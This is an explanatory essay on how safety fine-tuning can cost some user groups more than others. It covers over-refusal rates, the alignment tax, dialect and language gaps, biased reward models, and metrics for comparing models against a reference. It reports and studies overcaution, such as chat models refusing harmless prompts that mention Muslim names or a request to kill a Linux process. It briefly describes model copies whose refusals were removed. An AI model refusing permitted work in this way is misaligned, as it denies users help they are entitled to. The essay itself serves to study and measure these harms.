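# Finding which users lose out after safety fine-tuning when nobody has labeled the groups

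## How safety training can cost some users more than others

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pre-training, it can continue almost any passage, including one that begins with a request for help making a weapon. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The part of this later training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests or soften harmful answers is called safety fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning has side effects that can affect some users more than others. One group can get worse answers than before while the average answer improves, and a developer who doesn't know which users belong to that group will see only the improvement.

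### The training stages

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-word objective as before. Much of the later work follows the training method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the job and that the example answers covered roughly 13,000 prompts.

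Preference training uses comparisons instead. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score. It is usually assumed that only the gap between two scores matters, so an answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chat model on new prompts to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that drops the separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy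 of the starting model. An AI model can make the choices in place of people. In their standard form, RLHF and DPO fit a single scale of quality to all the choices, regardless of who made them.

Refusal training applies these tools to harmful requests. In the simplest version, the developer collects such requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes on the pairs. OpenAI long trained ChatGPT's models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this boundary was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details for igniting a pyrotechnic compound when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused the same details when the request was worded more bluntly. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score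 by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a partial answer that stays within the rules can now score higher than a bare refusal. Yuan and colleagues found the resulting models both safer and more helpful on ambiguous requests. Users who lose out may now get vaguer answers, which are harder to count than refusals.

### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it refuses, or hedges on, a harmless request. In the standard example from 2023, which Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer, a routine task, and the model declines to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Such refusals have become less common. Lambert also cautions against blaming the training method alone, because the developer's choice of data, the standing instructions given to a deployed model and separate safety filters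 all affect what gets refused.

Models refuse harmless requests partly because harmful training prompts contain innocent wording as well as harmful wording, and a model trained to refuse those prompts learns both as cues. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced over-refusal to these innocent cues in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Over-refusal can occur even without labeling errors. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) examines why models trained on correctly labeled data still reject harmless queries. This suggests that the users at risk are those whose ordinary work or conversation shares vocabulary with harmful requests, since they will use the cues far more often than everyone else.

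*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. A model's over-refusal rate had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful requests (−0.03), so heavy over-refusal is not simply a side effect of making a model safe. Refusal rates also varied within single models. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the benign prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. That comparison was possible only because ToxiGen already labels the groups. It also concerns the people a prompt mentions, who may not be the people who typed it, and without an earlier version of the model to compare against, it cannot establish that safety training caused the gap.

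### The alignment tax

Over-refusal is one form of the alignment tax, the loss of ability or usefulness that comes with alignment training, whether or not the model refuses anything. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than the original GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary pre-training text into the training removed much of the loss, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and reading comprehension.

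Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a larger tax in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In two separate runs, they fine-tuned one such model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. The answers were short refusals in one run and included long written-out reasoning in the other.

| | Before safety training | After short refusals | After refusals with reasoning |
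|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| General mathematics (MATH500) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average accuracy | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

The losses are uneven even across three similar tests. In the gentler run, the model lost about 4 points on general mathematics and 10 on competition problems, although the competition set has only 30 questions, so 10 points is three questions.

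How much usefulness a model loses in safety training depends on the method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, argues against treating this loss as unavoidable. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected each training step by removing any conflict between the update that improves safety and the update that improves reasoning. Models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters became safer and over-refused less without losing general reasoning ability. However, the correction uses a pooled sample of reasoning tasks, so an update can preserve overall performance on that sample and still hurt a small set of prompts within it, or prompts outside it.

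Most measurements of the tax share this limitation. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pre-trained model's score on a general evaluation suite minus the safety-trained model's score, which gives one number for all users. A suite also covers only what its builders thought to include. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) checked for lost abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and acknowledges that its methods may harm abilities it did not measure.

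### How an average rises while a group loses

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are acceptable before safety fine-tuning, for every kind of user. Afterwards the figure drops to 60% for 2% of prompts and rises to 81% for the other 98%. The new average is

0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 81 = 1.20 + 79.38 = 80.58%.

The developer sees an overall gain of about half a point, while the users who send 2% of the prompts now get bad answers two times in five instead of one in five. With a group this small, a one-point gain for everyone else outweighs any loss of less than 49 points within the group. A closer look at an ordinary test set may not reveal the problem either. About 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts will come from the group, so its loss will appear as about four extra failures, mixed in with some 190 from everyone else.

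When developers update a model, the new version routinely gets some questions wrong that the old one got right, even when the average score rises. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied these losses, called negative flips, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On a set of 500 short programming tasks, the older models solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed between 17 and 40 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported more negative flips where the average gain from an update was small. These were general updates, so the flips cannot be attributed to safety training.

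A group can lose out when the answers that flip from right to wrong are concentrated on prompts that have something in common. If these flips are scattered at random, and other answers flip from wrong to right at least as often, each user loses on some prompts and gains on others, so flips alone do not show that any group has lost out.

### Measuring the change for one group

A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable feature, such as a language, a dialect, a topic or a task. For a slice S containing n prompts, let T(x) be the score of the safety-tuned model's answer to prompt x, and R(x) the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt. The reference model is the model without the safety training under study. The change in quality is then

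D(S) = (1/n) × Σ [T(x) − R(x)],

where the sum runs over all prompts in S. A regression slice is one where D(S) is negative. The score can be anything that measures quality: right or wrong, a rating from 1 to 10, or the average over several attempts, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Using the same prompts for both models matters, because a slice full of hard questions then gets no worse a D(S) merely for being hard. Sun and colleagues compute essentially this quantity for reasoning tasks as a whole, and the step from their measure to D(S) is to work it out separately for each slice.

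D(S) keeps apart three situations that people often confuse. The groups and figures below are invented.

| Prompts from | Before | After | D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Speakers of a small language | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| Hospice nurses asking about doses | 85 | 76 | −9 |
| People who write in a regional dialect | 70 | 73 | +3 |

Speakers of the small language got poor answers before safety training and still do. Safety training did not harm them, and the remedy is probably more training text in that language. The nurses get worse answers than they did before safety training. The dialect writers get slightly better answers than before but have still fallen seven points behind everyone else. Whether that counts as a harm is partly a question of fairness, and a developer who looks only for negative values of D(S) will miss the gap.

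An audit of the tuned model alone would wrongly put the small language at the top of the list and miss the nurses, whose score of 76 looks unremarkable. Most existing search tools have the same flaw. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, for instance, count a model as underperforming on a slice when it does worse there than on the rest of the data, without comparing it to an earlier model. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, argue for using a reference model for this reason, and their measure, Safety Cost, also captures losses where neither model refuses. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found in real models that speakers of Indian and Nigerian English gained less from alignment, while question answering in Bengali got worse.

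Measuring what users lose from safety training requires a reference model, ideally one with identical training except for the safety part. The raw pre-trained model is a poor choice because it barely answers questions, so the benefits of learning to chat would hide any harm from learning to refuse. OpenAI built a pair close to the ideal for its work on safe-completions. The two models had the same architecture and the same remaining training data, and differed only in the style of safety training. Both had some safety training, so comparing them measures the difference between the two methods, not the effect of safety training itself.

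A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when the "before" model seems to be the right baseline. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write in a different style and measured how often it gave a definite answer to ambiguous social questions, where the right response is to say that one cannot tell. The restyled versions gave definite answers 0.8 points more often than the original model on average, while versions trained on the same prompts with the original, unstyled answers did so 1.5 points less often. This was not safety training, and the shifts were small, but changing only the example answers reversed their direction.

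### Why nobody has the labels

Developers rarely have a list of groups. If they did, they could sort the prompts by group, compute D(S) for each group and find the negative values. Most chat services do not ask users for their ethnicity, religion, disability or first language, and few users would welcome the question. The prompts that reach researchers may include even less information about users. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal details out of their training prompts. They used account numbers to limit each user to 200 prompts and to keep anyone from appearing in both the training and test data, but an account number does not show whether a user is, for example, a nurse, so it cannot be used to check whether nurses get worse answers.

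Rules written to protect people from discrimination can make unequal treatment harder to measure, because they restrict some of the obvious ways to label groups. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, aimed at high-risk systems and subject to conditions. Guessing a trait from someone's writing may well fall under the same restrictions, and some guesses will be wrong.

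Better data on protected traits would still miss many of the people affected. Safety training changes how a model responds to what people write, and protected traits don't identify locksmiths, crime novelists, beekeepers who buy oxalic acid, or people who type in short fragments without punctuation. A complete list of groups is also impractical because these characteristics combine. Twenty languages, thirty occupations and fifty topics already give 30,000 groups, most of them too small to appear in a test set.

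Developers can see some risks in the training data without any user labels. InstructGPT's data was almost entirely English, and its contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data would usually not show a disagreement between two kinds of reader. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the average preference may be the wrong target, especially for text that affects a minority more than others. These are reasons to expect uneven results, but they don't show which groups came off worse.

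### What complaints leave out

User feedback can help a developer find badly served users, but it doesn't cover those who have already stopped using the service. Chat services have thumbs-down buttons, and Lambert lists subtler signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a new answer, sending an angry message, or closing the tab.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and each person sends ten prompts a week. One group gets bad answers 20% of the time and the other 40%. If half of the second group stops using the service, each group now receives 2,000 bad answers a week, and if they complain at the same rate, the developer gets equal numbers of complaints from each. The departures also raise the average. In the earlier example, once half of the harmed 2% have left, the average over the remaining traffic rises from 80.6% to about 80.8%.

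Users who stay can complain only about what they notice. An outright refusal is obvious, but a user who gets a thin answer usually cannot tell that the reference model would have given a fuller one. A thumbs-down may also come from someone annoyed at a correct refusal. If the developer trains the next model on these ratings, it will learn from the users who stayed, and its behaviour will reflect that bias.

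### Proposing and confirming

Without labels or trustworthy complaints, finding the users who lose out takes two steps. The first is to search a large set of prompts and answers for candidate groups and describe each one, for example as "questions about veterinary drugs" or "messages that mix Tagalog and English". This search is called slice discovery when the groups to look for aren't specified in advance. The second step is to confirm that D(S) is negative for a proposed group.

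One shortcut for proposing groups is to look at the prompts where the two models differ most. Sheng and Lu tested measures of this kind on ordinary model updates and found that none worked best across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence best predicted which correct answers would be lost on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, differences between the probabilities the two models gave to the same text more often added useful information. The models tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measures also flag single prompts, so somebody still has to work out what the flagged prompts have in common.

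Finding groups that may have lost out and confirming that they did require separate data. A search through thousands of possible groupings will always turn up a few that look bad by chance, so each candidate group has to be tested on a confirmation set that the search never used. A false lead wastes some time before confirmation rules it out, but a group that the search never proposes is never tested.

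## What chat training did to different users of Llama 2 and Mistral models

Several research groups that released chat models in 2023 also released the earlier versions, so outsiders could test a model before and after each stage of its training. Ryan and colleagues compared nine versions. Two were base models, which had only been pre-trained: Llama 2, from Meta, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. Six were versions of three chat models built on them, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling, each tested after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The ninth was Llama 2 Chat, for which Meta released only the finished model. All nine are small and several generations out of date.

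No two of these versions differed only in safety training, and the base models make poor reference models. Comparing the supervised fine-tuned model with the preference-trained model is a somewhat better guide to the effect of safety training, because it leaves out most of the benefit of learning to chat.

### Three varieties of English

The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of US, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gives spoken hints about a secret word while avoiding a list of forbidden words, and the other guesses. Ryan and colleagues kept the games that ended in a correct guess, cut each transcript just before that guess, and asked the model for the secret word. An answer counted as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

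The base models could hardly play. Llama 2 got about 5% right and Mistral about 8%, with a gap of about one point between dialects. After chat training the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which raised Mistral's accuracy by these amounts:

| Fine-tuned version | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
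| OpenChat 3.5 (later Starling) | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

All three groups gained, so none of them is a regression slice, but Indian speakers ended up about 14 to 16 points further behind US speakers. Preference training then changed little. In Zephyr, US English improved significantly again, while none of Starling's changes was significant.

It is less clear that fine-tuning created the inequality. A model that fails 92% of the time does about equally badly on every dialect, even if it understands some better than others. Fine-tuning taught the models to do the task, which may have exposed a difference that already existed after pre-training. The three sets of transcripts also contain different conversations, so some of the gap between dialects may come from harder words or vaguer hints. This doesn't affect the gain for any one dialect, since both versions of a model saw the same transcripts.

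Chat training does not always help US speakers most. It raised the accuracy of Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, by 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for US English and 2.4 for Nigerian English. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at first seemed to get worse. Ryan and colleagues looked at its answers and found that the chat version explained its reasoning first and ran out of space, because the test allowed only ten tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. With 100 tokens and the model's own chat format, accuracy rose after training and was again highest for US English. An automatic search for regressions would have reported the ten-token result as a loss for all three groups.

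### Why Bengali got worse

Ryan and colleagues tested other languages with multiple-choice reading questions and with a task in which the model copies the answer to a question from a short passage. Both tests cover the same nine languages. On the reading questions, scores rose significantly in most languages and fell significantly in none. On the copying task, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Every chat model did worse in Bengali, by 12.7 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 for Zephyr, 8.2 for Tülu and 0.8 for Starling.

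The developers intended to build English assistants, so the gains were more surprising than the losses. Ryan and colleagues ran two language-identification programs over the fine-tuning data and kept only the messages where both agreed. About 13% of Tülu's data was not English, mostly because of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English and contained no Bengali messages, while Tülu's contained 71. The paper gives Tülu's Bengali share as 0.000058%, but 71 out of about 1.32 million is roughly 0.005%, so the printed figure is probably a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake.

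The shortage of Bengali could explain some of the losses, but nobody has tested this by retraining a model with more Bengali. It can't explain them fully, because Tülu improved on the reading questions in all nine languages, including Bengali. The same users gained on one task and lost on another, so "Bengali speakers" is too broad a description of the slice that got worse. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that post-training still causes such losses in newer models, with six model families losing more correct answers than they gained.

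Language groups are unusually easy to check because a developer can detect languages in training data automatically, without asking anyone for personal information, and then test the model in those that rarely appear. Developers have no comparable program for identifying a group such as hospice nurses.

### Biased reward models

If a reward model scores some groups' writing or opinions higher, it might pass that bias on to the chat model it trains. Ryan and colleagues tested this with Starling, whose reward model is public. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They then filled in each of 181 countries as the answer and scored the results with the reward model. The United States came second, behind Morocco. Among the countries that also appear in Gallup surveys of US adults, the reward model's ranking was close to Americans' own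 (a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 survey and 0.85 with the 2023 survey).

The Starling chat model favored countries in an order close to base Mistral's, which had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these rarely came up in preference training, so the reward model had no opportunity to influence the answers. The models' opinions did shift on a different test, which compared their answers with international survey results. Base Llama 2 agreed slightly more with Nigerian respondents than with American ones, but Llama 2 Chat agreed more with the Americans.

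A biased reward model is therefore a reason to test a group, but the test has to use the chat model. The evidence here on African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation, comes from reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It then translated the prompts and answers into African American English with automatic rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

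One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the user asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher when the question was in African American English. Another scored a supportive answer above a bare refusal when someone asked where to have a sick dog put down, but reversed that ranking when the answers were in dialect. A chat model trained on scores like these might give its users both more unsafe answers and more needless refusals.

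Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give lower scores to text in the dialect. All 17 did on the machine-translated text. On pairs written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored the African American version lower and nine scored it higher. One of the nine was Tülu 2 DPO, which can serve as a reward model because DPO training leaves a measurable preference between any two answers. It scored the machine-translated dialect lower by about as much as it scored the human-written dialect higher. Neither result is conclusive, because the tweets had no prompts and reward models normally score responses to prompts. The drop in accuracy is more relevant to answer quality, but that finding comes entirely from machine-translated text.

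*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten series of models through training, including Tülu 2 and Zephyr, and scored how closely each reply matched the user's own way of writing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). For one model, OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.17 before chat training to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference training. The score for African American English started at 0.02 and fell to almost zero.

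The finished models answered nearly everyone in standard English. But in all ten series, preference training had favored replies that matched British and Australian spelling over replies that matched African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, after adjusting for how likely each reply already was. Kou and colleagues added that test after seeing some of the data. The analysis they had committed to in advance found an effect in the same direction in nine series, but it was clearly above zero in only two. Their measure also concerns style, and a dialect speaker may want a reply in standard English.

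Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured attitudes instead. They gave models the same message in African American and standard English and compared how strongly each version led the models to predict words such as personality traits. Preference training of Llama 3 8B and Mistral barely changed these associations. This agrees with the small effect of preference training in the word-guessing game, though such associations are only indirect evidence of worse answers.

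### Names in harmless prompts

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) counted Llama 2 Chat's refusals, which none of these dialect tests did. They started from hateful statements in ToxiGen, which Meta had used to check the model's safety, and worked out the stereotype behind each one. They then wrote a harmless, unfinished sentence on the same theme for the model to complete. For example, a statement linking Arabs with terrorism became a sentence in which somebody "got into the plane to". The sentences never mentioned a religion or ethnicity. Each one appeared with every name, and only the name changed.

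Chehbouni and colleagues ran the 1,792 resulting prompts three times on each of four models and labeled more than 21,000 answers by hand. The small, medium and large versions of Llama 2 Chat refused 22%, 27% and 40% of prompts with Muslim names, compared with 2%, 4% and 26% of prompts with names common among White Americans. The gap was narrower in the largest model only because it refused many more of the prompts with White names.

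These figures leave out refusals whose explanation contained a harmful assumption. For example, the model refused to finish a sentence about Mohammed boarding a plane, explaining that it would not refer to violent acts. When the sentence was about John, the model wrote that he flew to Hawaii. These refusals made up another 9% of the small model's answers for Muslim names and none for White names. An automatic toxicity detector rated every answer harmless because the refusals were polite and the insult came from the contrast with the answer for John.

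For comparison, Chehbouni and colleagues used Llama 1, which had received much less safety work. It never refused, and 6% of its completions were harmful. This makes safety training the likely source of the refusals, but Llama 1 is also older, had different pre-training, and received the prompts in a different format. Llama 2's base model would have been a better reference.

### Who is asking and who the question is about

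In these prompts, Mohammed is someone the user mentions. The user could be anyone, and loses out when the model doesn't finish the sentence. Muslims may well write more often about people with Muslim names, in which case they lose out more, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

Refusing a hostile request protects the group it targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for degrading requests and inserted 41 groups into each. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish, and least often when the target was American, Canadian, French, a man or a woman. French people therefore got less protection from degrading content, but this doesn't mean French users got worse answers to ordinary questions.

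Al Hasan and Biswas report refusals of both hostile prompts, where refusing is good, and harmless ones, where it is bad. They conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures support this mainly for one model, Airavata, which complied with 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, more than for any other group. Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a harmless message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. This user was also the subject of the message, and was worse off because of the refusal.

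A test of how a model treats different users needs prompts that give some sign of who is asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared two such signs by asking two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, White or Singaporean. In others, the only change was that the instruction was in African American English or Singlish. Stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate. Writing in dialect brought refusals close to zero, and the answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, though more negative in tone.

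The dialect was a single line that the researchers composed with help from a language model, so the results are better evidence of how models react to a few strong cues than of how they treat real speakers. Even so, the opposite results are a reason for caution about a common test method. Haq and Saldías describe earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short biographies before test questions and found lower accuracy and more refusals for users described as less educated, less fluent in English or living outside the United States. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. A test that relies on such introductions may find a penalty that most members of the group never face, or miss one that comes from how they write.

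Refusals can also depend on the combination of speaker and target. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared requests that named only the target of the humor with requests that also named the speaker. Refusal rates fell by about 15.6 points when the speaker was blind. Claude's refusal rate rose by 20 points when a straight speaker targeted a bisexual person. An audit that varies only the speaker or only the target will average over differences of this size.

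### When the mix of prompts creates the gap

One group can have a higher refusal rate than another simply because the test set contains more hostile prompts about it. In this invented example, a model treats two groups identically:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of hostile prompts | 60% | 60% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 5% | 5% |
| Share of the group's prompts that are hostile | 70% | 30% |
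| Raw refusal rate | 43.5% | 21.5% |
| Rate adjusted to an even mix | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The raw rates differ by 22 points, all of it due to the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by computing what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix as the whole test set:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × harmless share of the whole set) + (refusal rate on its hostile prompts × hostile share of the whole set).

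They then subtract the adjusted rate from the raw one, which gives 11 points for group A and −11 for group B. This difference measures how much the mix has distorted the raw rate. Their results table describes positive values as over-protection, but group A has a large positive value and gets no special treatment. To see whether a model treats two groups differently, one has to compare their adjusted rates.

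The correction was small because ToxiGen contains almost equal numbers of hostile and harmless prompts. For Llama-3-8B, it was at most 1.16 points for any group. The correction also cannot explain the high refusal rate Al Hasan and Biswas found for harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people, because that rate excludes hostile prompts.

Sorting prompts into two categories is crude, however, because harmless prompts about different groups can still differ in topic. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) notes that, in its own data, a model that refuses prompts about North Koreans may be reacting to international sanctions rather than nationality. Chehbouni and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same sentences for every name. Their method needs no correction, but it can only test sentences that make sense for every group.

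Whether to adjust for the mix of topics depends on the research question. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse more questions about drug doses, equally for everyone who asks. Nurses would show no gap after adjustment for topic, but they would still get worse answers than before because they often ask about doses. The adjusted figure shows whether the model reacts to the group itself. D(S) shows whether the group loses out, provided it is computed on prompts the group actually sends. Benchmark prompts can't be used for this because their mix of topics reflects the choices of the people who built the benchmark.

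### Groups chosen in advance

In all these studies, the researchers picked the groups before they ran any model, often because of practical limits. Ryan and colleagues tested US, Indian and Nigerian English because good transcripts existed. Chehbouni and colleagues began with ToxiGen's 14 groups and dropped four, including transgender people and people with disabilities, because a first name doesn't reveal membership. Al Hasan and Biswas took their categories from existing benchmarks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) covers 15 types of user, all defined by gender, race, religion or disability. None of these lists includes an occupation such as nursing or people who type in fragments.

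A listed group can also contain a smaller one that fares much worse. Among the Muslim names, Llama 2 Chat refused more often for Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima than for Shaheen and Jafar, so the group's average understated the problem for people with the most common names. Chehbouni and colleagues could find this only because they had deliberately included both common and rare names.

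## Does safety training cost speakers of other languages more?

The Llama 2 and Mistral comparisons could not separate the effects of safety training and learning to chat, because both changed at once. Yoon and colleagues tried to isolate safety training by comparing four safety-trained models with altered copies, in English and five other languages. They concluded that speakers of other languages "consistently" lose more, but their figures support this for two of the four models.

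### Building a reference model

Developers rarely publish a version of a model without its safety training. Some train "helpful-only" models, which skip the safety data, but they keep these private, and even these may have had some safety training. Yoon and colleagues instead used public copies of the four models with their refusals removed: Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Gemma-3-27B from Google, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba.

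A copy without refusals has still been through all the safety training. If that training also taught the model to give less detailed or more cautious answers, the copy may still give them, and comparing it with the original won't show that loss. Removing refusals can also damage a model. On tests of general ability, Gemma's copy scored below the original by 2.5 points in English and 4.8 points in Chinese.

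The removal worked much better on some models than on others. When Yoon and colleagues sent harmful requests in English, the original Gemma gave harmful answers 5% of the time and its copy 84%. For Llama the figures were 8% and 30%, so the copy still behaved safely most of the time. On one set of harmless English prompts, Llama's copy refused slightly more often than the original, 8% against 7%. Because Llama's two versions behave so similarly, comparing them will show little difference in any language, whatever safety training did.

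### Safety Cost

Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three public collections of harmless requests that look dangerous: XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains the most borderline cases. They had GPT-4o translate the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Both versions of a model answered every prompt. GPT-5-mini then compared the two answers for usefulness, with instructions to prefer real answers over refusals. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because AI judges often favor an answer for its position.

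The Safety Cost for a language L is the reference model's win rate, with ties counting as half a win:

Cost(L) = probability that the judge prefers the reference model's answer in language L.

The marginal Safety Cost compares that figure with English:

Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English).

Gemma's results in English and Korean show how this works:

| | XSTest | OR-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
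|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.0% | 7.5% | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Korean | 38.2% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.6% |

The marginal cost for Korean is 37.6 − 17.5 = 20.1 points.

The word "cost" is misleading here, because two equally useful versions would each win half the time, giving a cost of 50%. Both of Gemma's figures are well below that, so the judge preferred the safety-trained model in both languages. Counting a win for the tuned model as +1 and a loss as −1, D(S) is about +65 points for English and +25 for Korean. On this measure, Korean speakers gained less than English speakers but are not a regression slice.

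Even the tuned model's gains are doubtful, because some of them probably come from damage to the copy rather than from safety training. If the damage is about equal in two languages, the gap between them is more informative than either language's result alone.

### The results for four models

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
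| Gemma-3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +16.1 to +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +5.6 to +12.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −6.0 to +4.6 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −13.6 to −1.8 |

With Gemma and Qwen2.5, speakers of all five other languages lost more from safety training than English speakers did. With Llama this was true of three languages, and with Qwen3 of none. That is 13 of 20 comparisons, so the pattern is not consistent across models. The English results also vary far more between models than the average for the other languages does, so the size of the gap depends mostly on how well the tuned model did in English.

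Some of these gaps could be due to chance. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so a gap needs to be around 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This rough threshold is probably slightly cautious, because ties reduce the variation. All of Gemma's gaps reach it, as do all of Qwen2.5's except Chinese, but none of Llama's do. Four of Qwen3's five gaps also reach it, and in those four safety training hurt English more.

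Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama's cost in Thai was close to its cost in English because Meta officially supports Thai, but a result in their appendix doesn't fit this explanation. Llama's cost in French, which Meta also supports, was 60.4%, the highest of any language they tested and about 10 points above English.

A larger study of refusals also found no common direction across models. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 24 models requests in eight languages, most of them from users who wanted to gain power or take it from somebody else. Models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but which languages these were varied by model, and the differences largely canceled out on average. The same was true of requests that had nothing to do with power. The study had no reference models, and some of the refusals may have been justified, so it doesn't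 measure how much users lose from safety training. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the speakers who lose out with one company's model will also lose out with another's.

### Other explanations for the gap

An AI judge may favor longer answers. Gemma's reference copy typically gave answers about 0.7 times as long as the tuned model's in English, but slightly longer than the tuned model's in Korean. Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of answers with similar lengths, which kept about two-thirds of the data. Gemma's average gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. Length therefore explains only part of the gap. Matching on length may also leave out some of the harm, because if safety training shortens the answers in one language, the shorter answers are part of what its speakers lose.

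The gap could also come from a general difference between the two versions, unrelated to sensitive requests. To test this, Yoon and colleagues ran the same comparison on 300 everyday prompts. Gemma's average gap fell to 6.2 points, about a third of its original size, and Qwen2.5's fell to −0.1. Most of the disadvantage therefore appears only when a prompt looks dangerous. Chinese on Qwen2.5 is an exception, with a gap of 7.1 points on everyday prompts and 5.6 on sensitive ones.

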